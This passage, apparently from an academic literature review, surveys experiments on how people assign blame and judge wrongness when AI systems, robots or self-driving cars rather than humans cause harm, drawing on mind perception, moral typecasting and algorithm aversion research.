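Joo's descriptions raised both perceived agency and perceived experience, so it is unclear which increased blame. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) found that it is difficult to change one without changing the other. In four experiments, 2,702 people read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant. The versions differed in whether Corion could act independently and set its own goals (autonomy) and whether it could sense and feel (sentience).

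When the description mentioned only autonomy, participants also inferred that Corion was more sentient (d = 1.30), and when it mentioned only sentience, they inferred that Corion was more autonomous (d = 1.64). These inferences were much weaker when the description covered both capacities, but did not disappear. Sentience also increased the overall perception of mind more than autonomy did. Giving a chatbot emotional language may therefore lead users to think that it can make its own decisions.

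Pauketat and colleagues found that autonomy consistently made people see AI in general as more harmful, while sentience did so in only one of three experiments. Autonomy may therefore lead people to judge AI more harshly by making it seem dangerous as well as responsible. They did not measure blame, although in the story, Corion's boss blames it for a mistake.

People do not always blame a robot more when they see more agency in it. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) had 48 people in Japan play a game for money with a woman, a small robot and a computer, who made their choices in random order. Participants always won less than the researchers had led them to expect, and it was unclear whose choices were at fault. Participants who saw more agency in the robot thought it was less of a cause of the poor result, while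 those who saw more experience (the capacity to feel) in it held it more responsible.

The study is small and the links are correlational, but the result for agency makes sense. In Joo's and Dawtry and Callan's stories, everyone knows what the machine did. In the game, players first have to decide whether the robot was the problem, and they are less likely to suspect one that seems intelligent. Perceived agency can therefore make a machine a more fitting target for blame while also making people less likely to suspect it.

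The ability to decide also differs from the freedom to decide. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of experiments that asked people about a bank employee who processes loans with either an AI or a human teammate. Participants saw much less mind in the AI, but this did not explain how they assigned responsibility when something went wrong. In a separate experiment, perceived autonomy did explain it. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that people consider what an AI's role allows it to choose as well as what its mind is capable of. An AI that seems highly capable could therefore escape blame if people think it had no authority to act differently.

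### Whether human-like machines are judged like humans

Joo's study and Dawtry and Callan's compared machines with other machines, while Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, also included a human. Their 625 participants in the United Kingdom read about Alice, who was either a person or one of four machines that combined high or low agency with high or low experience. Alice then appeared in nine stories, including one in which she swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian, and another in which she gives women smaller raises than men.

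Participants rated how harmful, how intentional and how wrong each action was. The researchers then estimated how harm (H) and intention (I), each on a scale from 0 to 1, combine to predict wrongness (W):

- Human: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
- High-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI
- Low-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I

The HI term means that harm adds more wrongness when the act seems intentional. The equation for the low-agency machine lacks this term, so harm adds the same amount of wrongness whether or not the machine meant to cause it. Experience is not in the equations because its effects were inconsistent across the researchers' two statistical methods.

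Zhang and colleagues measured the average distance between the human equation and each of the others. The distance was 0.030 for the high-agency machine and 0.068 for the low-agency one, so people judged a machine more like a human when they believed it could plan and act. Believing it could feel made no reliable difference.

Becoming more like a human does not always mean a harsher judgment, as two extreme cases show. Putting H = 1 into the equations, with I = 0 for a pure accident and I = 1 for a fully deliberate act, gives these predictions:

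| Alice | Severe harm, pure accident | Severe harm, fully deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| High-agency machine | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Low-agency machine | 0.58 | 0.80 |

For a serious accident, the equations predict the harshest judgment for the low-agency machine and the mildest for the human. For serious deliberate harm, they predict the reverse order. The equations for the two machines predict equally harsh judgments when perceived intention is about 0.53. Most of the participants' ratings of intention were well below that, with a median of 0.2.

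These are predictions from a fitted model, and few real ratings lie at the extremes. The comparison also holds perceived intention constant, but people may think a low-agency machine intends less, which would make its action seem less wrong and offset part of the difference. Still, seeing less mind in a machine could lead people to judge an accident more harshly, because in the model a lack of intention excuses the machine less than it excuses a person.

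### Where the explanation fails

According to the simplest version of the mind perception account, people see less mind in AI than in humans, and they assign more blame when they see more mind. Both claims have good support, and together they predict that people will always blame an AI less than a human for the same act.

This prediction holds in several settings. In Maninger and Shank's work on everyday misdeeds, judgments such as ability and intention largely accounted for the lower blame for machines. Ladak and colleagues describe an experiment by Monroe and colleagues in which people blamed a "normal human" and a "cyborg" most for breaking norms, and an "advanced robot" less. Customers also forgive companies more easily for an algorithm's error than for an employee's. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) propose that people see less agency in an algorithm and so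 hold it less responsible for the harm. Their research included 10 studies with 2,999 participants, according to *Sorry, Siri*, an article from the McCombs School of Business.

People blame self-driving cars somewhat more than human drivers for crashes, although they would blame the cars much less if blame simply followed perceived agency. In Ladak and colleagues' survey, even the AI rated highest for agency scored less than half as much as an adult human. For moral agency, the Tesla scored 55 and the human scored 94.

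The account therefore explains differences in blame between AIs better than differences between AI and humans. It can explain why people blame Tony more than an unnamed algorithm, or a sophisticated military robot more than a basic one. In these comparisons, the researchers change little except how the machine seems. When a human replaces the machine, observers may also apply different expectations, feel differently about the wrongdoer and look for other people to blame, and any of these could outweigh the effect of perceived mind.

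General ratings of agency may also be the wrong measure for a specific task. Someone can believe that a car has little self-control and makes few plans, but sees in every direction and reacts faster than any driver. In the path model, blame for an accident depends on whether the agent could have prevented it, so beliefs about sensors and reaction times may matter more than beliefs about minds. Dawtry and Callan's findings on a military robot fit this reading, because the version that received more blame also had better sensors.

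### Possible repairs

Supporters of the mind perception account could try to explain the crash results by the kind of mind people see in AI. Gray and colleagues found that people saw some agency but almost no experience in their robot. Such an entity seems able to do wrong but unable to suffer, so people might hold it responsible without wanting to spare it. *Moral Typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) presents a related theory that people tend to cast an entity as either a doer or a receiver of moral acts.

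A machine's lack of feeling can explain why people blame it more only if that lack increases blame by enough to make up for the machine's lower agency. Most of the evidence points the other way. In Joo's first study, Ladak and colleagues' survey and Kawai and colleagues' game, people who saw more feeling in a machine held it more responsible. Zhang and colleagues came closest to a direct test, because they varied agency and feeling separately and included a human. They found no reliable effect of feeling, but they measured wrongness, so a direct test on blame is still missing.

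The best support comes from research on customer service. *Robots at Work* (Yam, Bigman and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of guests at a hotel staffed by robots, followed by a laboratory experiment. Service failures reduced satisfaction less when customers thought the robot could feel. The researchers had also expected failures to reduce satisfaction more when the robot seemed able to think, but they did not find this. People may therefore be more forgiving of a machine that seems able to feel, at least over poor service. However, satisfaction is a weak proxy for blame, and getting the wrong hotel room is much less serious than being hit by a car.

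People may also blame machines more because machines cannot feel remorse. A driver who kills someone will probably be horrified, and observers who imagine this may judge the driver less harshly. But the absence of remorse could also reduce blame. Dawtry and Callan point out that blame is meant to have consequences such as remorse and suffering, so an entity that can feel them may seem a more suitable target. Until someone measures which effect is stronger, we can't predict whether a lack of remorse raises or lowers blame overall. *How should robots apologize to restore satisfaction after a service failure?* (2023) proposes that how well a chatbot's apology works depends on how much feeling customers see in it, but this concerns satisfaction rather than blame. A proper test would vary whether a human driver shows remorse and compare both versions with a self-driving car.

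Sympathy for the wrongdoer is a more promising explanation because it could account for both halves of the pattern. Most adults have driven and can imagine making a fatal mistake, so they may make allowances for a driver that they would not make for a car. They are less likely to sympathize with a worker who insults a customer on purpose. Without that sympathy, they would blame a machine less than the worker because they see it as having less agency. Participants seemed to make allowances for the human driver's bad luck in Chu and colleagues' supermarket crash, which is consistent with this explanation, but the study did not measure sympathy. The results of Stojilović and colleagues count somewhat against it, because the gap in blame disappeared once participants had details of each agent's intentions and efforts. Those details should not remove sympathy for a human driver, although they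 may have drawn attention away from it.

Zhang and colleagues' equations suggest a way to fix this explanation without relying on feeling. If people give a low-agency machine less credit for not intending harm, they will judge its accidents more harshly than a human's and its deliberate acts more leniently. This matches the contrast between crashes and everyday misdeeds, and it has more direct experimental support than explanations based on remorse or sympathy. But the equations predict judgments of wrongness, which can differ from blame, as they did in Maninger and Shank's experiment.

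## Moral typecasting and the search for a culprit

Research on mind perception mostly concerns how people see the wrongdoer, but two related theories propose that the victim also affects whom people blame. According to moral typecasting, people tend to see someone as either a doer of right and wrong or a receiver of it, rather than both. According to the theory of the moral dyad, people understand a wrong as one mind deliberately hurting another, so a visible victim prompts them to look for a culprit. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian seems to fit both theories, because it acts, appears to feel nothing and leaves someone hurt. But most of the evidence comes from judgments about humans, and experiments with robots only partly support the theories.

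### Doers and receivers

A typical moral act, such as a theft or a rescue, involves two parties in different roles. Gray and Wegner propose that observers carry these roles over to other situations, so someone known for doing good or evil seems less sensitive to pain and pleasure, while someone known for suffering seems less deserving of blame or praise.

They tested both directions with stories about two men, Michael and Jeffrey. In one story, the men had stolen a car together, and Michael was genetically more sensitive to pain than Jeffrey. The 78 participants rated who was more responsible on a seven-point scale from "definitely Michael" to "definitely Jeffrey", with 4 meaning that they couldn't decide. They leaned slightly toward Jeffrey (4.41). In another story, both men promoted polluting policies at their company, but Jeffrey took the lead. The 42 participants blamed Jeffrey more (5.24),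 and when coffee spilled on both men, they thought Michael felt more pain (3.64).

The effect seems to depend on morality, not just on taking charge. When Jeffrey persuaded Michael to leave a restaurant without paying, participants thought Jeffrey would feel less pain from a fall. When he persuaded Michael to book particular flights, they saw no difference. The effect also applies to people who do good. In the final study, participants divided imaginary pain-causing pills between pairs of people, and they gave more to Mother Teresa and the Dalai Lama than to a high school teacher and a radiology technician. One participant reasoned that the Dalai Lama could bear the pain after everything he had done.

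Several of these effects are small, less than half a point from the middle of the scale. Gray and Wegner often asked participants to compare two people directly because pretests had shown that some effects were harder to detect otherwise. Many experiments on AI show each participant only one agent, so typecasting may make little difference in them. Gray and Wegner's studies did not include a machine.

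Typecasting predicts that people will readily see a machine as a doer, and so as a fitting target for blame, if it seems able to act but not to feel. It also suggests why they might be more lenient toward a human driver, whom they may see as a second victim if the crash leaves the driver injured or distraught. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) reports that people escape blame more effectively by presenting themselves as victims than as heroes. A car cannot easily present itself as a victim. However, applying typecasting to AI is an inference from research on people, and the tendency to hold machines more responsible when they seem able to feel counts against it.

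### The moral dyad

Gray and colleagues treat typecasting as one result of a more general habit of comparing possible wrongs with a simple template. In this template, called the moral dyad, an agent intentionally makes a victim suffer. When people see only half of the dyad, they tend to fill in the other half, a process called dyadic completion. They imagine a victim when they see a wicked act, or an agent who intended the harm when they see unexplained suffering.

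If no human seems responsible, people may blame something else, such as an animal or God. In medieval France, a court tried and hanged a pig after someone found it next to a dead child. In the United States, strong belief in God is more common in states with poorer health. Neither example is strong evidence, since the pig may well have killed the child and the states differ in many ways besides health. Gray and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who received an unfair share of money were more likely to suspect that an intentional agent was behind it.

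Critics object that much of morality does not fit the template. *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting* (2012) argues that defining morality as a dyad is far too narrow and questions the data behind typecasting. Other psychologists, including Jonathan Haidt, distinguish concerns about loyalty, authority and purity from concerns about harm. People still condemn sex between adult siblings, for example, even when a story rules out harm.

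In response to this criticism, Gray and colleagues argue that people can perceive harm while denying that there is any. They compare this to feeling afraid on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon despite knowing that it is safe. They also cite an experiment on flag burning, which has no obvious victim. Participants who considered flag burning more immoral rated injuries such as a stubbed toe as more painful, but they did not rate unpleasant foods as more disgusting.

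That experiment is evidence that people link wrongdoing with suffering. But the theory becomes hard to refute if its supporters can infer a hidden victim whenever someone condemns an act. The dispute matters more for Maninger and Shank's scenarios about disloyal or disrespectful machines than for car crashes, where the victim is obvious.

### From an injury to blame

Bigman, Waytz and colleagues (2019) apply these ideas to machines in *Holding Robots Responsible*. They present no new data but expect people to hold a robot more responsible if it seems aware of the situation, acts intentionally, appears to have free will, looks human or can cause more harm. They think robots will seem to have more free will as their workings become harder to understand, because predictable behavior looks less free.

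In the path model, observers look for information about whether the agent acted intentionally. Bigman and colleagues also expect the harm itself to make a robot seem more intentional, which would lead people to hold it more responsible.

Three experiments published in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2022 let us check parts of this sequence. In the first, 276 people in the United States read about Lucy, who maintains machines at an auto-parts plant, and George, an intelligent robot that welds plates onto truck bumpers. George crushes Lucy's head, killing her. In one version, George does this intentionally after learning that it can work faster without her. In another, it malfunctions and fails to recognize her. The third gives no explanation except that George was not supposed to be there that day.

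Participants rated Lucy's injury as extremely severe in all three versions. They also rated the act as very wrong, even when it was an accident (6.10 on a seven-point scale, against 6.75 when it was intentional). People normally excuse accidents to some extent, so the high rating fits the idea that suffering alone can suggest a wrong. Participants may also have thought that someone had been careless with a dangerous machine.

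Bigman and colleagues suggest that when people cannot find a person to hold responsible, they look for other agents, such as corporations or gods. Participants could blame several others besides the robot for Lucy's death. They blamed the developers most, then the company, and George least.

**Attributing intention.** Most people who received no explanation apparently did not suspect that George meant to kill Lucy, which counts against the idea that a terrible injury makes people see intention. Their average rating of intention was 2.98 out of 7, much closer to the rating for the malfunction (2.10) than to the rating for the intentional killing (6.09). It may have been slightly higher than the malfunction rating because of some suspicion, but we would also expect this when a story does not rule intention out.

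Participants blamed George more when it killed Lucy intentionally than when it malfunctioned (d = 0.65), and blame was in between when the killing was unexplained. Blame for the company and the developers hardly changed. The result for George is consistent with both the path model and the moral dyad, in which intention increases blame.

The second experiment replaced Lucy's death with a cut that needed at most a few stitches. Its 186 participants again blamed George more when it acted intentionally, and this time they also blamed the company and the developers more. In the third experiment, George ignored Lucy's commands and cost the company about a fifth of its quarterly profit. The 151 participants still blamed George more when it did so intentionally, so this effect does not require an injured person. A supporter of the moral dyad could reply that the company was the victim, but people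 do not usually think companies can suffer.

Comparing the first two experiments roughly tests whether a robot seems to have more of a mind when it does greater harm. When George acted intentionally, its average agency rating was 5.53 after the death and 5.49 after the cut, and its rating for the capacity to feel was 2.65 after the death and 2.82 after the cut. The experiments used different participants, but the ratings give no sign that the robot seemed to have more of a mind when it killed the victim than when it cut her.

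Intention had a clearer effect. In both experiments, participants saw George as more capable of planning and feeling when it harmed Lucy intentionally than when it malfunctioned. Perceived feeling, but not perceived agency, statistically accounted for part of the increase in blame. The increase in perceived feeling fits poorly with typecasting, which predicts that an intentional wrongdoer will seem less able to feel.

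The agency result is less informative than it looks, because the agency questions included whether George could recognize someone, and George failed to do that in the fatal version of the accident. The result for feeling is harder to dismiss. The first story said it was unclear whether George felt remorse, which might have led participants to think about its feelings, but the story about the cut had no such line and produced a similar difference.

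### Whether harmful robots seem to have less mind

Research on dehumanization, the denial of human qualities to others, leads to a different prediction about wrongdoers than typecasting does. Typecasting predicts that doing evil, like doing good, should make someone seem more of an agent. But in the six studies in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* (Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza, 2016), people saw less agency in harmful agents than in neutral or kind ones. This held for both people and corporations, and in the studies that tested it, participants' dislike of the harmful agents did not fully explain the effect.

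Swiderska and Küster (2020), in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, tested the two predictions with robots. In their first experiment, 125 people read about an elderly man who trips and a care robot that either attacks him or fails to support him. Participants thought the attacking robot had less agency and consciousness, but they saw no clear difference in its capacity to feel. However, they did not consider the attack very intentional (2.86 out of 7). They may have assumed that a care robot that attacks its patient is broken, which would explain why it seemed less capable.

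The second experiment showed 112 people a picture of a robot threatening the man with a club, reaching out to help him or doing nothing. Participants rated the helpful robot as more capable of feeling than either of the others, but their ratings of agency did not differ significantly. The helpful robot's expression may have looked like fear for the man, which would itself suggest feeling.

In the third experiment, 129 people watched an animation in which a human or a robot either kicked a man in the back or ran to help him as he fell. Participants saw less agency, consciousness and feeling in the attacker than in the helper, and the difference was similar for the human and the robot.

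These results favor dehumanization over typecasting, but less strongly than Swiderska and Küster conclude. Their agency scale included items on understanding other people and knowing right from wrong. Participants who rated an attacker low on these items may have been criticizing its morals rather than doubting that it could plan or control itself. The third experiment also had no neutral character, so kindness may have raised the helper's score as much as cruelty lowered the attacker's.

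The factory experiments seem to contradict these findings, because participants saw more mind in George when it harmed Lucy intentionally. The difference may come from what they compared the attack with. In the factory experiments, the alternative to an attack based on something George had learned was a malfunction. In the animation, it was a competent rescue. An attacking robot could seem more capable than a broken one but less capable than a rescuer. This would also fit the first care-robot experiment if participants took the attack for a malfunction, but no experiment has compared all of these cases directly.

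Dehumanization also complicates the idea that people blame an agent more when they see more agency in it. People severely condemn cruel humans while seeing less agency in them. They could likewise blame a harmful robot more while seeing less mind in it. Swiderska and Küster cannot show whether this happens, because they asked how wrong the act was, not how much the robot was to blame.

Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, studied robots as victims. Each of 253 people saw a picture of a human or robotic character facing a hand that held either a taser or a flower. Some characters had a burn on the face. Participants saw more mind in the burned characters, whether human or robotic, as the moral dyad predicts. The object in the hand did not significantly affect perceived mind.

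The study therefore supports the idea that visible suffering makes a victim seem more able to feel, but it does not show that intention is needed. It also provides no direct evidence about how people blame a robot that causes harm. Küster and Swiderska did not test whether a damaged machine attracts some of the sympathy that people give to victims. If it does, typecasting implies that people would blame it less.

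### Tests that include a human

Most of the evidence on robots comes from comparing one robot with another, so it cannot show whether typecasting or the moral dyad explains why people blame AI and humans differently. A few relevant experiments have made matched comparisons between AI and humans.

Participants who watched Swiderska and Küster's animation thought that the robot could feel much less than the human (2.91 against 5.32 on a seven-point scale). Yet across the kicking and helping versions, they did not judge the robot's behavior detectably more wrong or more intentional than the human's. If a lack of feeling made people much harsher toward a wrongdoer, a difference might have appeared. But small differences are hard to detect with 129 people, and judgments of wrongness can differ from judgments of blame.

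Unexpectedly, participants also thought that the elderly man in the animation suffered slightly less when the other character was a robot (5.68) than when it was a human (6.09). Swiderska and Küster suggest that the same injury may seem less serious when a lesser mind inflicts it. If so, machines might receive less blame because their victims seem less hurt. The comparison was exploratory and averaged ratings across the kicking and helping versions, so the result needs a separate test.

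*Good Robots, Bad Robots* measured blame as well as perceived mind. Participants judged humans and robots that upheld or violated six kinds of moral norm, first in an online survey and then in a smaller laboratory study with live responses. The results suggest that people may judge the behavior similarly whether a human or a robot performs it. This is hard to reconcile with the large difference in blame that Maninger and Shank found, and it doesn't support the idea that people are generally harsher toward machines because they cast them as doers.

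Stuart and Kneer's fertilizer story comes closest to testing whether a victim's suffering increases blame for a machine, because it varied both the agent and whether anyone fell ill. The moral dyad predicts more blame when people fall ill, but participants blamed the robot that knew of the risk less when people fell ill than when no one did. If they did this to avoid excusing the humans involved, the search for a culprit can reduce blame for a machine as well as increase it.

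The crash studies are compatible with typecasting but did not test it. They found that people blame self-driving cars more, but did not measure whether people saw the car as a doer or the human driver as a victim. It is therefore only an inference that a machine's lack of feeling increases blame for crashes, or that a badly injured pedestrian makes people see more intention in a car than in a driver. Researchers could test both ideas by describing the same crash with a human driver or a self-driving car, and varying how badly the pedestrian is hurt and whether the human driver is injured. If typecasting explains the extra blame for self-driving cars, people should blame an injured driver less than an unhurt one, which would widen the gap between the car and the driver.

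## Different standards for machines: outcomes, expected accuracy and hard choices

People could see as much mind in a machine as in a person and still hold the two to different standards. They may care more about the outcome when a machine acts, expect it to make fewer mistakes, or want it to choose differently when every option harms someone. These explanations lead to different predictions about accidents, discrimination and life-or-death choices, and none fits all the evidence.

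### Intentions and outcomes

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, compared reactions to people and machines across dozens of short scenarios. They randomly assigned 5,904 people in the United States to read about either humans or machines doing the same things, with about 150 to 200 participants in each condition. In most scenarios, participants rated how harmful, intentional and wrong the action was.

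In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a coastal town. The person or machine in charge can save half the town for certain or try to save everyone with a 50% chance of success, and the attempt to save everyone fails. Participants judged the decision to take the risk more harshly when a machine made it. In several scenarios about accidents and bad luck, including this one, they on average rated the human's action as more right than wrong and the machine's as more wrong than right.

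Participants, however, condemned humans more than machines for biased decisions about hiring, promotion and university admissions. They also gave humans more credit for correcting such decisions.

To look for a common pattern, Hidalgo and colleagues used more than 27,000 individual responses to estimate how perceived harm (H) and perceived intention (I) combine to predict wrongness (W):

W = B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI + η + ε

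Harm and intention run from 0 to 1. Wrongness runs from 0 for "extremely right" to 1 for "extremely wrong", with 0.5 as neutral. The term η captures each participant's general tendency to judge harshly or leniently, and ε is the variation that the model leaves unexplained. The researchers estimated the equation separately for humans and machines:

| Weight | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (B₁) | 0.182 | 0.345 |
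| Intention (B₂) | −0.163 | −0.168 |
| Harm × intention (B₃) | 0.513 | 0.303 |

In a pure accident, where intention is 0, raising harm from 0 to 1 adds 0.345 to the predicted wrongness of a machine's action, almost twice the 0.182 it adds for a human's. When harm is 1, raising intention from 0 to 1 adds 0.350 for a human (0.513 − 0.163), more than twice the 0.135 it adds for a machine (0.303 − 0.168). The negative weight on intention alone means that a harmless act seems more right when someone does it on purpose, which makes sense because some of the scenarios describe good deeds.

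People judge both humans and machines mainly by outcomes. Hidalgo's summary of the finding in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes," overstates the difference. Perceived harm alone accounted for more than 40% of the variation in judged wrongness for both humans and machines, while perceived intention alone accounted for 2% at most. Intention matters because it makes harm seem worse, and more so for a human than for a machine.

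Hidalgo also argues that people do not simply favor humans over machines. A fixed preference for humans would make every machine action seem worse by the same amount, but the gap between judgments of machines and humans changes size, and even direction, from one scenario to another. This rules out a uniform bias, although a general dislike of machines could still be one influence among several.

### A crash and a biased pay decision

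Zhang and colleagues' equations allow a fuller worked example because they include a constant. Combining the four machine versions of Alice gives a single machine equation to set beside the human one:

- Human: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
- Machine: W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI

Suppose Alice swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian. An observer rates the harm at 0.8 and the intention at 0.1. The predicted wrongness is 0.38 if Alice is a human and 0.50 if Alice is a machine. Now suppose Alice gives women smaller raises than men, and the observer again rates the harm at 0.8 but the intention at 0.9. The predicted wrongness is now 0.82 for the human and 0.77 for the machine.

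The second gap is small because the example assumes that people see as much intention in the machine as in the human, and they usually don't. Hidalgo and colleagues found that people tend to attribute either a lot of intention to a human or very little, while their ratings for machines cluster in between. In the car crashes, participants saw slightly more intention in the machine than in the human. In the discrimination scenarios, they saw less. The last column of this table adjusts the machine's intention in those directions, using made-up ratings:

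| Alice's action | Human | Machine, same perceived intention | Machine, adjusted intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injures a pedestrian | 0.38 (I = 0.1) | 0.50 (I = 0.1) | 0.53 (I = 0.2) |
| Gives women smaller raises | 0.82 (I = 0.9) | 0.77 (I = 0.9) | 0.64 (I = 0.5) |

In this example, the gap for the crash comes mostly from the different weights, and the gap for pay comes mostly from people seeing less intention in a machine. Hidalgo and colleagues similarly concluded from their own data that differences in perceived intention largely explained why participants judged humans more harshly for unfairness, but not why they judged machines more harshly for physical harm.

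The two sets of estimates disagree about acts that seem highly intentional. In Hidalgo and colleagues' equations, extra harm counts more against a human than a machine once perceived intention exceeds about 0.8, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' equations it counts more against the machine at every level of intention. Both predict that people judge machines more harshly for accidents, which is the more reliable result.

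A more serious problem is that participants rated harm and intention after learning whether a human or a machine had acted. Someone who already disapproved of the machine might have rated the harm higher to match. Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge this and call their use of these ratings a "heroic assumption" that they do not themselves believe. The model describes well how the ratings correlate, but it cannot prove that people apply different weights when judging humans and machines. It also predicts wrongness rather than blame.

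This explanation is partly connected to mind perception, since Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that perceived agency helps determine how much weight people give to intention.

### Expecting machines not to err

A mistake can also seem worse because nobody expected it. Research on this idea grew out of studies of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than a person. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five studies in which participants predicted real outcomes, such as how well MBA students would do. Some first saw forecasts by an algorithm or a person, and those who saw the algorithm make mistakes lost confidence in it and became much less likely to rely on it.

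Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, describe a later experiment by Prahl and Van Swol, in which participants made 14 forecasts about the management of surgical operations. They received good advice at first and then one piece of bad advice. Those who thought the advice came from a computer reduced their reliance on it more than those who thought it came from a person. The usual explanation is that people expect humans to be imperfect and automation to be perfect, so the same error surprises them more when a machine makes it.

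These experiments measured trust, but people can stop trusting something, such as a faulty navigation app, without blaming it. Renier and colleagues therefore measured several reactions to the same mistake. Their participants read that either a human or an algorithm had wrongly rejected John's application for a job or mortgage. The main analysis included 709 people, who answered on five-point scales.

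Participants found the mistake less acceptable when the algorithm made it (2.59) than when the human did (2.81), and they felt slightly worse about its consequences. Yet they blamed the algorithm less (3.38, compared with 3.81 for the human) and held it less accountable. The difference in blame (d of about 0.6) was larger than the difference in acceptability (about 0.35).

However, they forgave the algorithm less than the human and were more willing to stop using it (3.38) than to fire the human (2.44). These two options are not equivalent, because a person who is fired loses a job. Still, people may see an algorithm's mistake as a reason to repair or replace it, and a human's mistake as a reason to blame and perhaps forgive the person.

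Renier and colleagues also tested whether higher expectations lead to harsher reactions. They told some participants that the algorithm usually performed better than humans and others that it performed equally well. The two groups found the mistake about equally acceptable and felt equally bad about it, and there was no detectable difference in blame. Participants may have expected near-perfection whatever they were told, in which case the experiment barely changed their expectations. But the experiment was designed to test this explanation and did not directly support it.

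Customers are more lenient toward an algorithm's error than an employee's, which also counts against this explanation. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), customers react less negatively to the algorithm's error when another technology supervises it. If people expected machines to be perfect, a second machine should have raised their expectations and made the failure look worse.

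### A greater burden to behave well

Expectations can concern good behavior as well as accuracy. In *Good Robots, Bad Robots*, Banks had 402 people watch videos in which either a woman or a humanoid robot, both called Ray, answered questions about moral dilemmas. Another 92 people asked Ray the questions in person. Participants rated how good each answer was and how responsible Ray was for it, and then how moral and trustworthy Ray seemed.

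In the live version, people who thought the human had behaved badly and was responsible for it rated her less moral and less trustworthy. The robot got lower ratings when people thought it had behaved badly, whether or not they held it responsible. Banks concludes that machines may bear a greater burden to behave morally, regardless of how much credit or blame they deserve. This resembles Renier and colleagues' result in that people can think less of a machine for what it did without considering it especially blameworthy.

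One of Banks's results conflicts with the research on discrimination. When the live robot gave an unfair answer, participants rated it 2.14 out of 7 for goodness, compared with 4.38 for the human. When it gave a fair answer, they rated it higher than the human (6.33 against 4.94). We would expect this pattern if people hold machines to a higher standard of impartiality. However, the question touched on workers losing their jobs, which may have made an unfair robot seem threatening. The live study was also small, and Banks could not randomly assign people to the human or the robot because the robot was too large to move between sessions.

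Renier and colleagues collected their data before chatbots became widely popular. People who have since seen chatbots make mistakes may no longer expect machines to be perfect, so a machine's error should surprise them less. Dong, You and Li (2025) provide some newer evidence about driving in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, but they measured how permissible it was for a human or an AI to make the decision, not blame. In their first experiment, 141 of 254 participants said they had experience with fully self-driving vehicles.

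Participants rated the decision-maker before and after learning how an unavoidable crash ended. They generally preferred a human to decide. But in a second experiment, where the choice was between the driver's life and a pedestrian's, ratings were more likely to fall after the outcome if the decision-maker was human. This pattern is the reverse of algorithm aversion, but it is only weak evidence against algorithm aversion because neither decision-maker made a mistake, and the human's ratings may have had more room to fall.

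### The perfect driver

Observers may turn their expectations into blame by imagining what should have happened instead. When a car hits a child who runs out from behind a parked van, an observer might compare a human driver with an ordinary careful driver, who needs a moment to react. The same observer might compare a self-driving car with a perfect driver, who would have noticed the child behind the van and already slowed down. The crash then looks avoidable only for the car. Hidalgo writes in Scientific American that people tend to compare AI with perfection instead of with a human who does the same thing.

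This idea could explain why Franklin and colleagues found a clear gap in blame only in novel and complex situations. In a simple situation, an ordinary driver should have avoided the crash, just as a perfect car would, so people would blame the human and the car alike. In a difficult one, an ordinary driver might also have crashed, which excuses the human but not the car. The idea could also explain why extra details about the driver and the car removed the gap in Stojilović and colleagues' study, since those details left less room to imagine a perfect car.

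Neither study asked participants what they had imagined, so this is still an interpretation. A study could test it directly by describing the same crash and adding that no existing sensor could have detected the child in time or, for a human driver, that no human eye could have. If people compare the car with a perfect driver, the added information should reduce blame for the car more than for the human.

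The comparison with a perfect driver applies less well to hiring. Most people know roughly how a perfect driver would avoid the collision, but a perfect recruiter is harder to picture. Readers of John's story may have thought more about who had a duty to treat him properly, which might be why they blamed the algorithm less even though they found its mistake less acceptable.

### Sacrificing one to save several

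Some harms occur without any mistake, because every available choice leads to someone's death. Philosophers and psychologists often study such choices with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Diverting it is the utilitarian choice, meaning the one with the best overall consequences. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill an innocent person whatever the consequences would not divert the trolley.

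Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, set a moral dilemma in a coal mine. A repairman or an advanced repair robot sees four miners in a train that has lost its brakes. The train will hit a wall and kill all four unless the repairman or robot switches it onto a side rail, where it will kill another miner. In two online experiments with 316 people, participants expected the robot to switch the train more strongly than they expected the human to, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. They blamed the human more for switching the train than for doing nothing.

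The researchers' explanation is that people apply different norms to robots and humans. People may want a robot to save as many lives as possible, but hesitate to demand that a human kill someone. Scheutz and Malle hope such comparisons will help set moral and legal requirements for robots that can take or save lives.

Later studies by members of the same group found similar results. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz report three more experiments in which people blamed robots more for inaction than for action and showed the opposite pattern for humans. Zhang and colleagues note that people in that research judged a human-like robot more like a person, so appearance seems to influence which norm people apply. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found similar patterns of blame in the United States and Japan.

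Hidalgo and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the mine scenario. An appendix to *How Humans Judge Machines* reports that 711 people judged both the repairman and the robot. In the version closest to the original, participants blamed the human more than the robot (45 versus 37 out of 100), and they blamed action more than inaction by the same margin. The difference between action and inaction did not depend on whether the agent was human.

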